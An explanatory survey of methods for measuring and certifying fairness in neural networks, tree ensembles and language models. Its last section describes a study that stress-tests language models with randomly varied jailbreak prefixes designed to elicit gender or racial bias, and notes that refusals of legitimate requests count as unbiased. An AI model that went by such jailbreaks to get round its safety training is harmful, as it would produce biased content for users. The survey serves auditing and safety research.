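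Earlier tools could handle only small networks. According to Kim and colleagues, Libra needed several hours for a network with 20 hidden neurons, and DeepGemini was tested only on networks with up to about 250. Biswas and Rajan's Fairify divides the input space into a fixed number of parts in advance and has a solver look for one violation in each. For one German network, it found violations in 194 of 201 parts and proved six fair, or 3% of the space. FairQuant proved 58% of the same space fair because it could keep splitting the parts that contained violations.

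On the Adult networks, Fairify proved less than 1% of the space fair in 30 minutes. The comparison is harsh because Fairify was not designed to measure what share of the space is fair. It had 16,000 parts to check and could spend up to 100 seconds on each. If it used the full 100 seconds every time, it would check only 18 parts in 30 minutes, or about 0.1% of the space.

### Why the largest network took only 101 seconds

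The largest COMPAS network has 10,000 hidden neurons in ten layers. FairQuant proved it fair for 97.59% of the input space and unfair for 2.40%, leaving nothing undecided (the percentages don't add up to 100 because of rounding). On an Adult network with only 200 neurons, FairQuant took eight minutes and left three quarters of the input space undecided.

The difference comes mostly from the size of the input space. The COMPAS data have six input features, one of which is race, and the other five seem to have few possible values. For each of the seven networks, dividing the number of unfair pairs FairQuant found by the unfair share gives about 625, which is apparently the number of pairs in the whole space. The German data have 20 features, which allow more than 435 trillion possible people.

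Trying every pair would have been faster than FairQuant. If the ten layers are equally large, the network has about nine million weights. Running it on both members of 625 pairs would take about 11 billion multiplications, or 11 seconds at a billion per second.

The small input space saved time by limiting the number of blocks. Splitting 625 pairs down to single pairs produces at most 1,249 blocks, including those that are later split, so FairQuant spent at least 0.08 seconds on each block of the COMPAS network. For the 200-neuron Adult network, it stopped splitting at 61,324 blocks that contained a known violation, so it must have examined at least 122,000 blocks, at less than 0.004 seconds each. At 0.08 seconds each, that many blocks would have taken nearly three hours. The COMPAS result shows that FairQuant can calculate bounds for a large network, but not that it can cover a large input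 space with such a network.

### A limit on unfairness from above only

FairQuant found pairs that get different decisions in all 25 networks trained on the other three data sets, including 71,012 pairs in one Adult network. But it proved 0% of the space unfair in each network.

One reason is that a block counts as unfair only if every pair in it gets different decisions. Unfair pairs lie between the network's cut-off for one group and its cut-off for the other. If the two cut-offs are close together, only very small blocks fit between them.

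FairQuant also stops before it reaches such small blocks. Once a block is the result of 15 splits, FairQuant tests up to ten random pairs from it. If one is unfair, FairQuant stops splitting the block and leaves it undecided. It stops after 20 splits even if it has found no unfair pair. The Adult data have 12 features besides gender, so 15 splits halve each feature little more than once on average. Stopping when a pair is unfair saves time, but it abandons the blocks where further splitting would be most likely to prove unfairness.

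A low certified fraction therefore doesn't show that a network is unfair. The Adult network with 71,012 known violations is provably fair for 19.12% of the space, so its unfair share could be anywhere from close to zero to 80.88%. The three Adult networks with the most neurons have the three lowest certified fractions. This suggests that loose bounds are part of the cause, since errors in the bounds tend to build up in larger networks.

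Sampling gives a better estimate of the true shares. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested networks from the Fairify and FairQuant studies on 100,000 random inputs each. Two of these networks have the same accuracy as networks in FairQuant's results and are probably the same ones.

| Network | Highest unfair share that FairQuant's proof allows | Unfair share in the random sample |
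|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender, 24 neurons | 9.31% | 0.65% |
| German, age, 50 neurons | 67.33% | 8.77% |

If the networks and input ranges match, FairQuant's limits are correct but 8 to 14 times too high. They are too loose to show which of two networks is fairer, but they can still be useful to someone who needs a guarantee, for example that a network treats at least 90% of all possible pairs equally.

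Kim and colleagues point out that allowing more splits would improve the results. Most runs had time for more, since 27 of the 32 ended within a minute and the limit was 30 minutes. But each further round of splitting can double the number of undecided blocks.

### Bounds from both sides

The exact counter that Marzari and colleagues built in 2023 avoids one-sided results by running two checks on each block before splitting it. The first looks for an input that violates the requirement, and the second looks for one that satisfies it. If either check proves that no such input exists, the block doesn't need to be split. Any verifier that always gives a definite answer can run the checks, but the exact counter is too slow for most networks.

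The faster method, CountingProVe, follows a single path through the splits. It samples some violating inputs, cuts the space at their median so that about half the violations fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining block is small enough to count exactly. If that block contains n violations after s cuts, the estimate is n × 2ˢ. The estimate is correct on average even if the cuts are uneven, because each side has a one-half chance of being kept and its count is doubled if it is.

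To get a lower bound on violations, CountingProVe divides each run's estimate by a safety factor of 2^β and takes the smallest result from t runs. By Markov's inequality, which limits the probability that a positive quantity far exceeds its average, a single run gives a bound that is too high with probability at most 1/2^β. The smallest result is too high only if all t runs are, which happens with probability at most 1/2^(βt). With β = 1 and seven runs, this probability is below 1%. Applying the same procedure to the inputs that satisfy the requirement gives an upper bound on violations. Marzari and colleagues tested CountingProVe on safety requirements such as those for aircraft, but it could also count unfair pairs if the verifier ran two copies of the network.

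Decision trees allow guaranteed upper and lower bounds. In a decision tree, each input passes a series of threshold tests, such as "income below 300", and ends at a number. A *tree ensemble* adds up the numbers from many trees. Its decision can change only at one of the thresholds, so the thresholds divide the input space into boxes within which every input gets the same decision. A neural network's decision boundary usually runs diagonally through the space, so some boxes contain both decisions however finely the space is split.

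Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, use this structure in a tool called BoxQTE. Their example has three trees that decide on loans from an applicant's income (0 to 1,000), age (0 to 100) and race (coded 0 to 4). An applicant gets the loan if the total is above zero, which is always the case below the age of 50. The totals for older applicants are:

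| Income | Race 0 or 1 | Race 2 | Race 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 300 | −0.77 | −0.62 | 0.30 |
| 300 to below 600 | 0.25 | −0.62 | 0.30 |
| 600 or more | 1.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

For every applicant in the first two rows, changing their race to at least one other race would reverse the decision. These applicants cover 60% of the income range and half of the age range, so the model is unfair for 30% of the input space and fair for 70%.

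BoxQTE finds such regions automatically. For each box, a solver lists the boxes with the opposite decision that a change in the protected attribute can reach. BoxQTE then calculates which part of the first box is unfair. Suppose the finished boxes cover a share B of the space and their unfair parts cover a share U. The fair share of the whole space must then satisfy

B − U ≤ fair share ≤ 1 − U.

If 40% of the space has been proved fair and 20% unfair, the fair share is between 40% and 80%. The user can stop at any time and still have valid bounds. BoxQTE works on the largest boxes first, which quickly narrows the gap between the bounds. In one test, the bounds were 1.4 percentage points apart after 250 seconds, compared with 60.5 points without this ordering.

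### What BoxQTE achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained ensembles of 50 trees, each with a depth of at most three, on the four data sets above and a set of law school records. They ran 25 tests of fairness or robustness with a limit of ten minutes each. BoxQTE found the exact share in all 25, taking 131 seconds on average.

For comparison, they adapted the splitting method of FairQuant and DeepGemini to trees. The best of three versions, which splits at the trees' thresholds, finished nine of the ten tests that changed only the protected attribute, and was faster than BoxQTE on three of them. In the other 15 tests, numerical features could also differ by up to 10% of their range, and none of the three versions finished. BoxQTE's main advantage is therefore in handling this tolerance.

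When only the protected attribute changed, the fair shares ranged from 91.83% for age in the Bank data to 100% for race and gender in the Adult data. The Adult results each took less than 0.1 seconds, perhaps because no tree tests those features. As with NPAQ's queries, a perfect score does not rule out bias through features linked to the protected attribute.

BoxQTE may not scale to much larger ensembles. Fifty trees with eight endpoints each have up to 8⁵⁰ (about 10⁴⁵) combinations of endpoints. Most combinations are impossible because their tests contradict each other, but Zhao and colleagues note that the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble.

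### The effect of a confidence threshold

BoxQTE can also restrict the count to people for whom the model's confidence exceeds a threshold κ. One reason is that organizations often do not act on uncertain predictions. Another is that a tolerance makes some violations unavoidable. If a decision depends on income at all, two people with almost the same income will fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. With a threshold, the fair share becomes

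1 − (unfair inputs with confidence above κ) / (all inputs with confidence above κ).

In this definition, only the first person in a comparison has to exceed the threshold.

The confidence threshold can change the fair share a lot. In the loan example, a confidence above 70% requires a total above about 0.85 or below about −0.85. No total in the two unfair rows is that far from zero, so the fair share rises from 70% to 100% with the same model. The threshold excludes 54% of the input space, including every unfair case. A fair share with a confidence threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports how much of the space the threshold excludes. Zhao and colleagues ran 15 tests with κ = 0.7, and BoxQTE finished them all, but they report only the running times, not the shares.

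### Percentages of test cases

Other recent tools report fairness percentages that do not refer to the whole input space. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) measures how severe a violation is. Its tool, HyFair, takes one person, tries all combinations of protected attributes, and sorts the resulting scores into bands five percentage points wide. If the scores fall into many bands, the network's prediction for that person depends heavily on protected attributes. In one Adult network, the worst case covered 19 bands. On average, fewer than four of the about 2,245 violations per run were that severe.

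HyFair also reports a "success rate", which is the share of the inputs generated during its search that are violations. For the first Adult network in the Fairify collection, this rate was 30%, 53% or 67%, depending on the search method, so it is not a property of the network alone. FairQuant proved the network of the same name fair for 91% of the space, but it uses a different definition of fairness. HyFair varies several attributes at once and looks for differences in scores, while FairQuant changes only gender and looks for different decisions.

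HyFair starts with a solver that either finds a violation or proves that none exists. Akash and colleagues report that it certified two Bank networks as fair, but in their own results Fairify found violations in both. In one network, the scores for a single person fell into as many as five bands on average, so at least that network's certificate seems to be wrong. FairQuant also found thousands of unfair pairs in both networks.

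Violations can be hard to remove even after they are found. When Akash and colleagues retrained one Adult network on the unfair cases, the success rate rose from 57% to 81%. Ma and colleagues instead use a repair method that comes with a proof. They choose 100 people from the training data and calculate bounds on the network's output for all versions of each person. They first adjust the earlier layers to narrow these bounds. A solver then changes the last layer so that both bounds for each person lie on the same side of the cut-off.

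In nine tests with a single protected attribute, the average unfair share among the 100 people fell from 9.22% to zero, and this result is certain. Ma and colleagues also estimated from random samples that the average unfair share across all inputs fell from 4.79% to 0.33%, while accuracy fell by 2.27 percentage points. They report the relative reduction in unfairness as a 93.16% improvement "on the entire input space". Running FairQuant on the repaired networks would show how much of this improvement is provable.

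*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a general verification tool that includes a "Verified Fairness" score, the proportion of tested inputs for which the tool can certify fairness. For individual fairness, each certificate covers a continuous neighbourhood around an input, so it applies to more than a single person. But the score depends on which inputs someone chose to test.

Tighter bounds on pairs could make whole-space proofs more effective. FairQuant calculates the intervals for women and men separately, so they don't reflect that the two people in each pair share all other features. In the hiring example, the separate intervals allow a man's output to be from 3.4 below to 2.6 above that of the matching woman. Tracking the difference through the network instead narrows this to between 0.6 below and 0.1 above. If a woman's output is above 0.6, the matching man must therefore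 get the job too.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, track such differences neuron by neuron. When the bounds are too loose, they split the problem into two cases, depending on which copy of the network has the higher value for a given neuron. Their method solved more of 817 problems about whether similar inputs always give similar outputs than methods that split on the neurons of a single copy. These are yes-or-no results, and none concern fairness. Turning them into shares would take extra work, because the inputs in each case do not generally form a box whose size is easy to calculate.

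## Group fairness when people are weighted by how common they are

FairQuant and BoxQTE give every possible person the same weight, but an employer or a bank usually wants to know how a network treats the people who actually apply. That requires a *population model*, an input distribution that weights each profile by its share of the population. The verifier then adds up the profiles' weights instead of counting the profiles.

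### When rare profiles dominate the count

Suppose a bank sorts loan applicants into 100 profiles, and men and women have the same mix of profiles. Network A accepts men and refuses women in 20 profiles, which cover only 2% of applicants. Network B does the same in two profiles, which cover 20% of applicants. Both networks treat men and women alike in all other profiles. For simplicity, suppose also that both networks accept 50% of men, whether or not profiles are weighted by how common they are.

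| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles treated unfairly | 20% | 2% |
| Applicants with those profiles | 2% | 20% |
| Women accepted, equal weights | 30% | 48% |
| Women accepted, real applicants | 48% | 30% |

A plain count makes network A look ten times as unfair as network B. Among real applicants, network B is ten times as unfair.

### Three possible verdicts

A common test for demographic parity is to divide one group's rate of favourable decisions by the other's and compare the result with a threshold:

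P(yes | woman) / P(yes | man) ≥ 0.8.

Here P(yes | woman) is the probability that the network accepts a woman. Among real applicants, network A passes with a ratio of 0.96 and network B fails with 0.60. If everyone were weighted equally, A would fail and B would pass.

A verifier usually has only a lower and an upper bound for each rate. The ratio is lowest when the women's rate is at its lower bound and the men's rate is at its upper bound, and highest in the opposite case.

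| Women's rate | Men's rate | Ratio | Verdict at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–45% | 45–55% | 0.55–1.00 | none yet |
| 42–43% | 49–51% | 0.82–0.88 | proved fair |
| 33–35% | 49–51% | 0.65–0.71 | proved unfair |

This test protects only the group in the numerator. A network that accepts 60% of women and 30% of men has a ratio of 2 and passes.

Other studies limit the difference between the rates. An example in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points. The two tests can conflict. Rates of 2% and 4% are two points apart, but their ratio is 0.5. Rates of 79% and 90% have a ratio of 0.88 but are 11 points apart.

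### Adding up the weight of boxes

*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) describes the approach with a hiring example. One program decides whom to hire based on college ranking and years of experience, and a second generates random applicants, producing common combinations of the two more often. The probability of being hired is then the volume of the region of inputs that lead to a job, with each part weighted by how likely it is.

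*Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) presents FairSquare, a tool that fills this region with non-overlapping boxes. The weight of each box is easy to calculate, and the total is a lower bound on the probability. This bound rises as FairSquare finds more boxes. For a modified version of the hiring program, the lower bound on the ratio exceeded 0.9, which proved the program fair. FairSquare's verdicts are certain for the given population model, but the tool is slow because it finds the boxes with a logic solver.

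Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, replace the solver with the kind of layer-by-layer bounds that FairQuant uses. Their tool, PV, starts with the whole input space as one box and with bounds of 0% and 100% on each probability. It then repeats these steps:

1. Select the undecided boxes with the most weight.
2. Calculate bounds on the network's output for each box.
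3. If the answer is "yes" throughout a box, add its weight to the lower bound. If it is "no" throughout, subtract its weight from the upper bound.
4. Stop if the bounds settle the verdict. Otherwise, split the boxes that are still undecided.

PV does this for four probabilities at once: that a person is a woman, that a person is a woman whom the network accepts, and the same two for men. For each sex, dividing the second probability by the first gives the acceptance rate.

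The network f from the eight-row table shows how PV can stop early. It outputs 1 when x₃ = 1 and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is 1. The protected attribute is x₁, and x₁ = 0 marks the disadvantaged group. As before, in both groups, x₂ = 1 for nine people in ten and x₃ = 1 for half, independently of x₂.

The block x₃ = 0 contains half of each group and always gets 0, so both upper bounds fall to 50%. In the group with x₁ = 1, everyone with x₃ = 1 gets the favourable decision, so that group's rate is exactly 50%. In the other group, the block x₂ = x₃ = 1 contains 45% of people and always gets 1, which raises the lower bound to 45%. The ratio must therefore be between 0.9 and 1, so PV can report that f is fair without examining the remaining 5% of the disadvantaged group. With equal weights, the ratio would be 0.5 and f would fail.

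PV needs a population model from which it can calculate the weight of any box. Many models allow this, including *Bayesian networks*, which specify how the probability of each feature depends on a few others. PV can also handle features with an unlimited range by splitting off larger and larger values until the remaining tail has little weight.

The bounds are certain apart from computer rounding errors, which Boetius and colleagues do not address. They prove that PV eventually reaches a verdict if it splits every feature often enough and no probability mass or ratio lies exactly on a boundary. Their fastest rule for choosing splits does not meet the first condition. Splitting the longest side of a box at regular intervals restores the guarantee and takes only slightly longer.

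### Where PV runs out of time

Boetius and colleagues first compared PV with FairSquare on FairSquare's own benchmark. It has three networks that predict high incomes from age, years of education and, in one network, capital gains. Each has only one or two hidden neurons. The benchmark combines each network with three population models and two fairness tests, one for everyone and one for people aged 18 or over. This makes 18 problems with a threshold of 0.85.

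PV solved all 18, each in less than a minute. FairSquare solved 14 within the 15-minute limit. On those 14, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare.

Six of the problems have a known answer because they use a population model in which sex is independent of every other feature. None of the networks receives a person's sex as an input, so under this model men and women must get the favourable decision at the same rate, whatever the network computes.

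The second benchmark, MiniACSIncome, is more demanding. Boetius and colleagues built it from US census records of about 100,000 people and trained networks to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. The smallest version uses only sex. The larger versions add, in order, type of employer, education, working hours, marital status, race, household relationship and age. Each network has ten hidden neurons, and the time limit was one hour.

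| Input features | Possible profiles | PV's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 seconds |
| 2 | 16 | 41 seconds |
| 3 | 382 | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 38,000 | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 190,000 | 6 minutes |
| 6 | 1.7 million | 11 minutes |
| 7 | 31 million | 22 minutes |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | over an hour |

PV proved the first seven networks unfair. From the fourth feature to the seventh, each added feature less than doubled the time, though it multiplied the number of profiles by 5 to 18. Adding age then multiplied the number of profiles by almost 80, and PV could not finish. The experiments ran on a ten-year-old desktop computer, so better hardware would probably raise the limit somewhat.

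Trying every profile was faster than PV for up to three features and slower for more, though this may depend on how well the researchers optimized the code that tries every profile. Running the largest network on all 2.4 billion profiles takes about 1.7 trillion multiplications, or about half an hour at a billion per second. Looking up each profile's weight would take more time, but a well-written program might still solve the case that PV could not.

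With four input features, PV took about the same time whatever the network's size, up to 10,000 neurons in one layer or ten layers of ten neurons each. Boetius and colleagues note that the larger networks were no more accurate, so their decision boundaries may be no more complicated. Large networks with more complicated boundaries could be much harder to verify.

### Sampling, logic and Markov chains

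Sampling gives up certainty for speed. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) presents VeriFair, which draws random people from the population model and stops when it has enough evidence for a verdict. To estimate the rate for women, it draws people of both sexes and discards the men. Unlike FairSquare, VeriFair can be wrong, but the user can make the chance of error extremely small.

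This is a good trade-off for common decisions. Sampling 26,500 people of each sex gives estimates accurate to within about one percentage point, and would probably solve the eight-feature problem within seconds unless the ratio is very close to the threshold.

Justicia, which Ghosh, Basu and Meel introduced in 2021, uses *stochastic satisfiability*, a form of logic in which a solver chooses the values of some variables and the others are random. Here the solver chooses the protected attributes, and a person's other features are random. It finds the group with the highest probability of a favourable decision and the group with the lowest. This is similar to the search for a trojan trigger, with a group in place of the trigger. The answer is exact for the assumed probabilities, and it covers combinations of attributes, such as sex and race together. But the classifier has to be easy to write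 as a logical formula, as decision trees and linear classifiers are.

Sun and colleagues use the network to learn a *Markov chain*, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. In the simplest version, the states are the person's sex and the network's prediction. The tool runs the network on random inputs and records how often it makes each prediction for each sex. It continues until it can guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the error in the estimated probabilities is below a chosen limit.

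Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a simple statistical test could produce the same result. The chain is still useful because it can include states for hidden neurons, which lets the tool identify the neurons that contribute most to unfairness and adjust their weights. By default, the tool draws all inputs with equal probability, so the result describes real people only if the user supplies a population model.

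The census data example also seems to use too few samples. It reports an error limit of 0.5 percentage points with 95% confidence from 2,850 inputs, or about 1,400 for each sex. For a rate near 20%, 1,400 samples would give an error of about two points. The stated accuracy is plausible only if the network makes the same prediction for nearly everyone.

Newer methods try to choose better boxes. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) sample points near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs and fit a decision tree to them. The tree divides the space into boxes that tend to follow the boundary, and layer-by-layer bounds then prove which boxes are entirely safe or unsafe. This gives a guaranteed range for the probability of safe behaviour.

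On nine aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, the range was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide after at most six and a half minutes. A basic version of PV's method did not finish in two hours. This comparison exaggerates the advantage over PV, because the basic version always splits the longest side of a box, which is much slower than PV's usual rule. On the FairSquare benchmark, the basic version solved only eight of the 18 problems.

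The method of Li and colleagues still gives wide ranges for networks with more inputs. For rocket-landing controllers with nine inputs, the ranges were between 8 and 65 points wide. The method also assumes that inputs follow a normal distribution, which suits sensor noise better than features such as occupation or marital status.

Wang and Tsiotras split on the values of neurons instead of inputs. This works well in ordinary verification, but the resulting regions are usually not boxes, which makes their weight harder to calculate.

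### A proof about the wrong population

All these guarantees apply only to the assumed population, which may be unrealistic. The population models in the FairSquare benchmark give some weight to impossible people, such as those with a negative age. Boetius and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with each feature limited to a realistic range.

The largest network passed all six of its tests under the original population models. Those proofs were correct, but the models described a population that could not exist. Under the realistic models, the network failed three tests, and PV could not settle a fourth in 15 minutes. It still passed the other two, but no network in the benchmark could fail those because they treat sex as independent of the other features.

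A population model fitted to real data can also be misleading. Boetius and colleagues trained 20 networks on the four-feature version of MiniACSIncome, and PV proved two of them fair. But their accuracy figures on the test data imply that these two networks predict high incomes for about 28% and 32% of women, compared with 47% and 49% of men. The ratios are about 0.59 and 0.66, so both networks would fail at a threshold of 0.8. Either PV used a much lower threshold, or men and women differ less in the population model than in the data.

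Boetius and colleagues fitted that model to the data set they used to train the networks. They advise against this in real audits, where experts should build the population model carefully. They also suggest that an auditor could choose a population that is likely to expose unfairness. A network that passes under many plausible populations is a safer choice than one that passes under a single best guess.

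The population can also change after the proof. For the network f, the ratio equals the share of people with x₂ = 1, as long as x₂ and x₃ are independent and equally common in both groups. The network passes when that share is 90%. If the bank expands to a region where only 70% of applicants have x₂ = 1, the ratio falls to 0.7 and the same network fails.

*Imprecise probabilities* partly solve this problem. The user specifies a range of populations instead of a single one, and the verifier calculates bounds that hold for all of them. If the share with x₂ = 1 is between 85% and 95%, the ratio for f is also between 0.85 and 0.95, so f passes for every population in the range.

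The relationship between features can be uncertain too. Allowing for more uncertainty makes a proof more trustworthy but harder to obtain. Suppose we know that 90% of people have x₂ = 1 and 50% have x₃ = 1, but not how often the two occur together. At least 40% of people must have both, and at most 50% can, so the ratio is between 0.8 and 1, which is just enough to pass. If the share with x₂ = 1 could also be as low as 85%, the ratio could be as low as 0.7, and we could not reach a verdict.

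*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses *probability boxes*, which give lower and upper limits on the share of people below each value of a feature. An earlier method of this kind gives guaranteed bounds for ReLU networks, but the bounds are often too loose.

Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, also allow the relationship between features to be uncertain, and carry both kinds of uncertainty through every layer. They have not yet implemented the method, and its computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer. Even a working version would protect the user only if the real population lies within the specified range.

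### Passing one fairness test and failing the other

A network can satisfy individual fairness for every possible person and still fail demographic parity. The largest network in the FairSquare benchmark does this because it never receives a person's sex, but sex is related to the features it does use. Similarly, a bank that accepts everyone with savings above a certain amount treats men and women with equal savings alike, but if 50% of men and 30% of women have that much, the ratio of women's acceptance rate to men's is 0.6. Boetius and colleagues consider this form of individual fairness insufficient, since a developer can satisfy it by withholding the protected attribute from the network.

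A network can fail demographic parity without making biased errors. In the MiniACSIncome test data, about 28% of women and 44% of men earn more than $50,000, so a network that predicted everyone's income perfectly would have a ratio of 0.64 and fail at a threshold of 0.8. Whether that is a fault depends on how the predictions are used. A lender may want accurate predictions of income, but an employer who used them to set salaries would preserve the existing gap.

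A network can also satisfy demographic parity while treating every pair unfairly. The earlier network that outputs 1 when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1 does both, but it satisfies parity only because x₂ is 1 for half of the people. If x₂ were 1 for 90% of people, the network would output 1 for 90% of the group with x₁ = 0 and 10% of the group with x₁ = 1.

Individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only if both groups have the same mix of profiles. Each profile then gets the same decision in both groups and is equally common in each, so both groups receive each decision at the same rate. A proof that every matching pair is treated alike holds for any population, but it establishes demographic parity only for populations that meet this condition.

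## Sampled certificates of bias in language models

A language model is a neural network that writes text one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. Neither formulas nor region-by-region proofs can handle a language model of useful size. There are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of up to 2,000 tokens, and the bounds that verifiers calculate layer by layer become too loose in very large networks. Companies also keep the weights of many leading models secret. An auditor can still draw prompts at random, check the answers, and calculate what the sample proves about all other prompts.

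### What a sample can prove

Suppose that a prompt drawn from some distribution leads to a violation with unknown probability p. The chance of seeing no violations in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5% for some value of p, then n clean draws rule out that value with 95% confidence. The highest value that remains possible satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 200 draws without a violation, the violation rate is therefore at most 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

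To show that the violation rate is at most one in a million, an auditor needs about three million draws without a violation. At two seconds each, these would take ten weeks unless the auditor ran many at once. If one draw is a violation, the auditor needs about 4.7 million in total. Sampling does not protect against a secret trigger, because random prompts will almost never contain it.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* can be calculated for any number of violations, k. Its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer violations would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. It uses exact binomial probabilities, so it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the rate and the number of draws. Splitting the 5% between the two limits makes each slightly looser than a one-sided 95% limit. With no violations,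 the upper limit is about 3.7/n, or 1.8% for 200 draws and 7.1% for 50.

As with other sampling estimates, the size of the input space does not matter, but the draws must be independent and come from the distribution that the claim is about. The auditor must also fix n in advance, because someone who checks after every batch and stops when the result looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

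### Deciding a threshold from queries alone

Baluta and colleagues' 2020 method uses sampling to decide whether a share is below a limit. They found a valid way for their tool, PROVERO, to stop sampling early. The simple approach is to take enough samples for the hardest case, where the true rate is right next to the limit. For a limit of 10%, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and a 1% chance of error, this takes 55 million samples.

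PROVERO runs easier tests first. It starts by comparing the limit with the most distant rates, 0% and 100%, which takes roughly 150 and 35 samples respectively. If neither test is conclusive, it halves the distance on each side and tests again with more samples. It divides the allowed 1% chance of error among all the tests it might run, which keeps the total at 1% or less. If the true rate is 30%, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples. This is more than necessary, since 100 samples would usually produce a 99% Clopper–Pearson interval that lies entirely above 10%.

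PROVERO was tested on 38 image classifiers with up to 50 million hidden neurons, whereas NPAQ could handle only about 50,000 parameters. For each image, PROVERO checked whether the network misclassified less than a set share of slightly altered versions. It reached a decision in more than 95% of cases and needed 27 to 687 times fewer samples than the simple approach. ERAN, a leading conventional verifier at the time, timed out on the five largest networks.

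PROVERO also works when the network's output is random, as long as the runs are independent. This suits language models, which usually generate tokens partly at random.

### From pairs of people to pairs of prompts

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied sampling to bias in language models. Its tool, LLMCert-B (QuaCer-B in an earlier version), draws sets of prompts that are identical except for the group they name, such as men or women. The group must be irrelevant to the request, so questions such as how to prepare for becoming a parent don't qualify. LLMCert-B sends each prompt to the model separately, and a judge program marks the set of answers as biased or unbiased. After 50 draws, the tool reports a 95% interval for the probability of an unbiased result. Each certificate takes a minute or two.

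The prompts came from two existing collections. One supplied 250 unfinished sentences about professions, which the model had to complete once for a man and once for a woman. The other supplied 48 stereotypes, each applied to black people and to white people. Within a certificate, these prompts stay fixed and only a random prefix in front of them changes. The study used three kinds of prefix:

- *Random:* 100 tokens chosen at random.
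- *Mixture:* a *jailbreak*, which is a text designed to get around a model's safety training. LLMCert-B inserts instructions from a second jailbreak at random and replaces about 1% of the tokens.
- *Noise:* the first jailbreak with small random changes to the numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. This requires access to the model's internals.

For the profession sentences, the results in percent of unbiased draws were:

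| Model | No prefix | Random | Mixture | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 99.9 | 93–100 | 90–99 | 73–89 |
| Vicuna 13B | 99.7 | 93–100 | 93–100 | 92–100 |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8 | 92–100 | 92–100 | 93–100 |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.8 | 93–100 | 91–100 | 93–100 |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0 | 92–100 | 22–42 | 30–52 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2 | 92–100 | 60–83 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5 | 92–100 | 44–67 | – |
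| GPT-4 | 99.8 | 92–100 | 80–96 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6 | 93–100 | 92–100 | – |

If none of the fifty draws shows bias, the interval is 92.9% to 100%, so "93–100" is the best possible score. With random prefixes, every model scores within about a point of that. A model that shows bias in one draw per thousand would usually get the same score as one that never shows bias.

The GPT-4 results are the best argument for testing a whole distribution. With the unmodified jailbreak, 99.9% of its results were unbiased, so a test with that one text would have found almost no bias. Random variations of the same text lowered that figure to 80–96%. Variation can also weaken a jailbreak. On the racial stereotypes, GPT-3.5 gave unbiased results 56.7% of the time with the original text and 66–88% of the time with the mixture.

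Each range in the table runs from the average of 250 lower limits to the average of 250 upper limits, so it reflects the uncertainty about a single sentence. The average over all 250 sentences is much more certain, because it comes from 12,500 draws, enough to estimate it to within about one percentage point. The ranges for Gemini and GPT-4 overlap slightly, but the difference between their averages is far too large to be due to chance.

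Individual certificates are much less stable than the averages. Suppose a model's true rate of unbiased results for one sentence is 90%. One run of 50 draws might contain three biased results, which gives an interval of 83–99%, and the next might contain seven, which gives 73–94%. Chaudhary and colleagues chose 50 draws because the average limits changed little with more. But with 10% of results biased, 200 draws would narrow a single interval from about 18 percentage points to 9.

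### Whose prompts the bound covers

The researchers added text to the jailbreak to encourage the model to show gender or racial bias. A low score under the mixture therefore measures how readily a model follows such an instruction, and is weak evidence of how it answers ordinary users. Without a prefix, every model scored at least 99.2% on the profession sentences, and scores on the stereotypes ranged from 88.7% for Vicuna 13B to 100%.

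Even the no-prefix scores apply only to these sentences. Chaudhary and colleagues advise developers to build their own distributions from prompts common in their applications. The calculation stays the same, but someone has to find a representative source of prompts and keep it up to date. The nine models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are no guide to current models.

High scores can be misleading too, because a refusal counts as unbiased. Llama and Claude often declined to answer, as did GPT-4 on the stereotypes. Refusing avoids a biased statement, but it doesn't help a user with a legitimate request.

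*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such certificates. A Lumos program describes how to build one random prompt, query the model and judge the answer. The system runs the program n times and calculates the interval. The paper includes a Lumos version of the LLMCert-B mixture test but reports no new bias results.

Lumos states the conditions for a valid interval. Each run must start from the same state, tools must not store answers between runs, and the judge must not change its behaviour. Lumos keeps its own random draws independent, but the user must make sure external tools meet these conditions.

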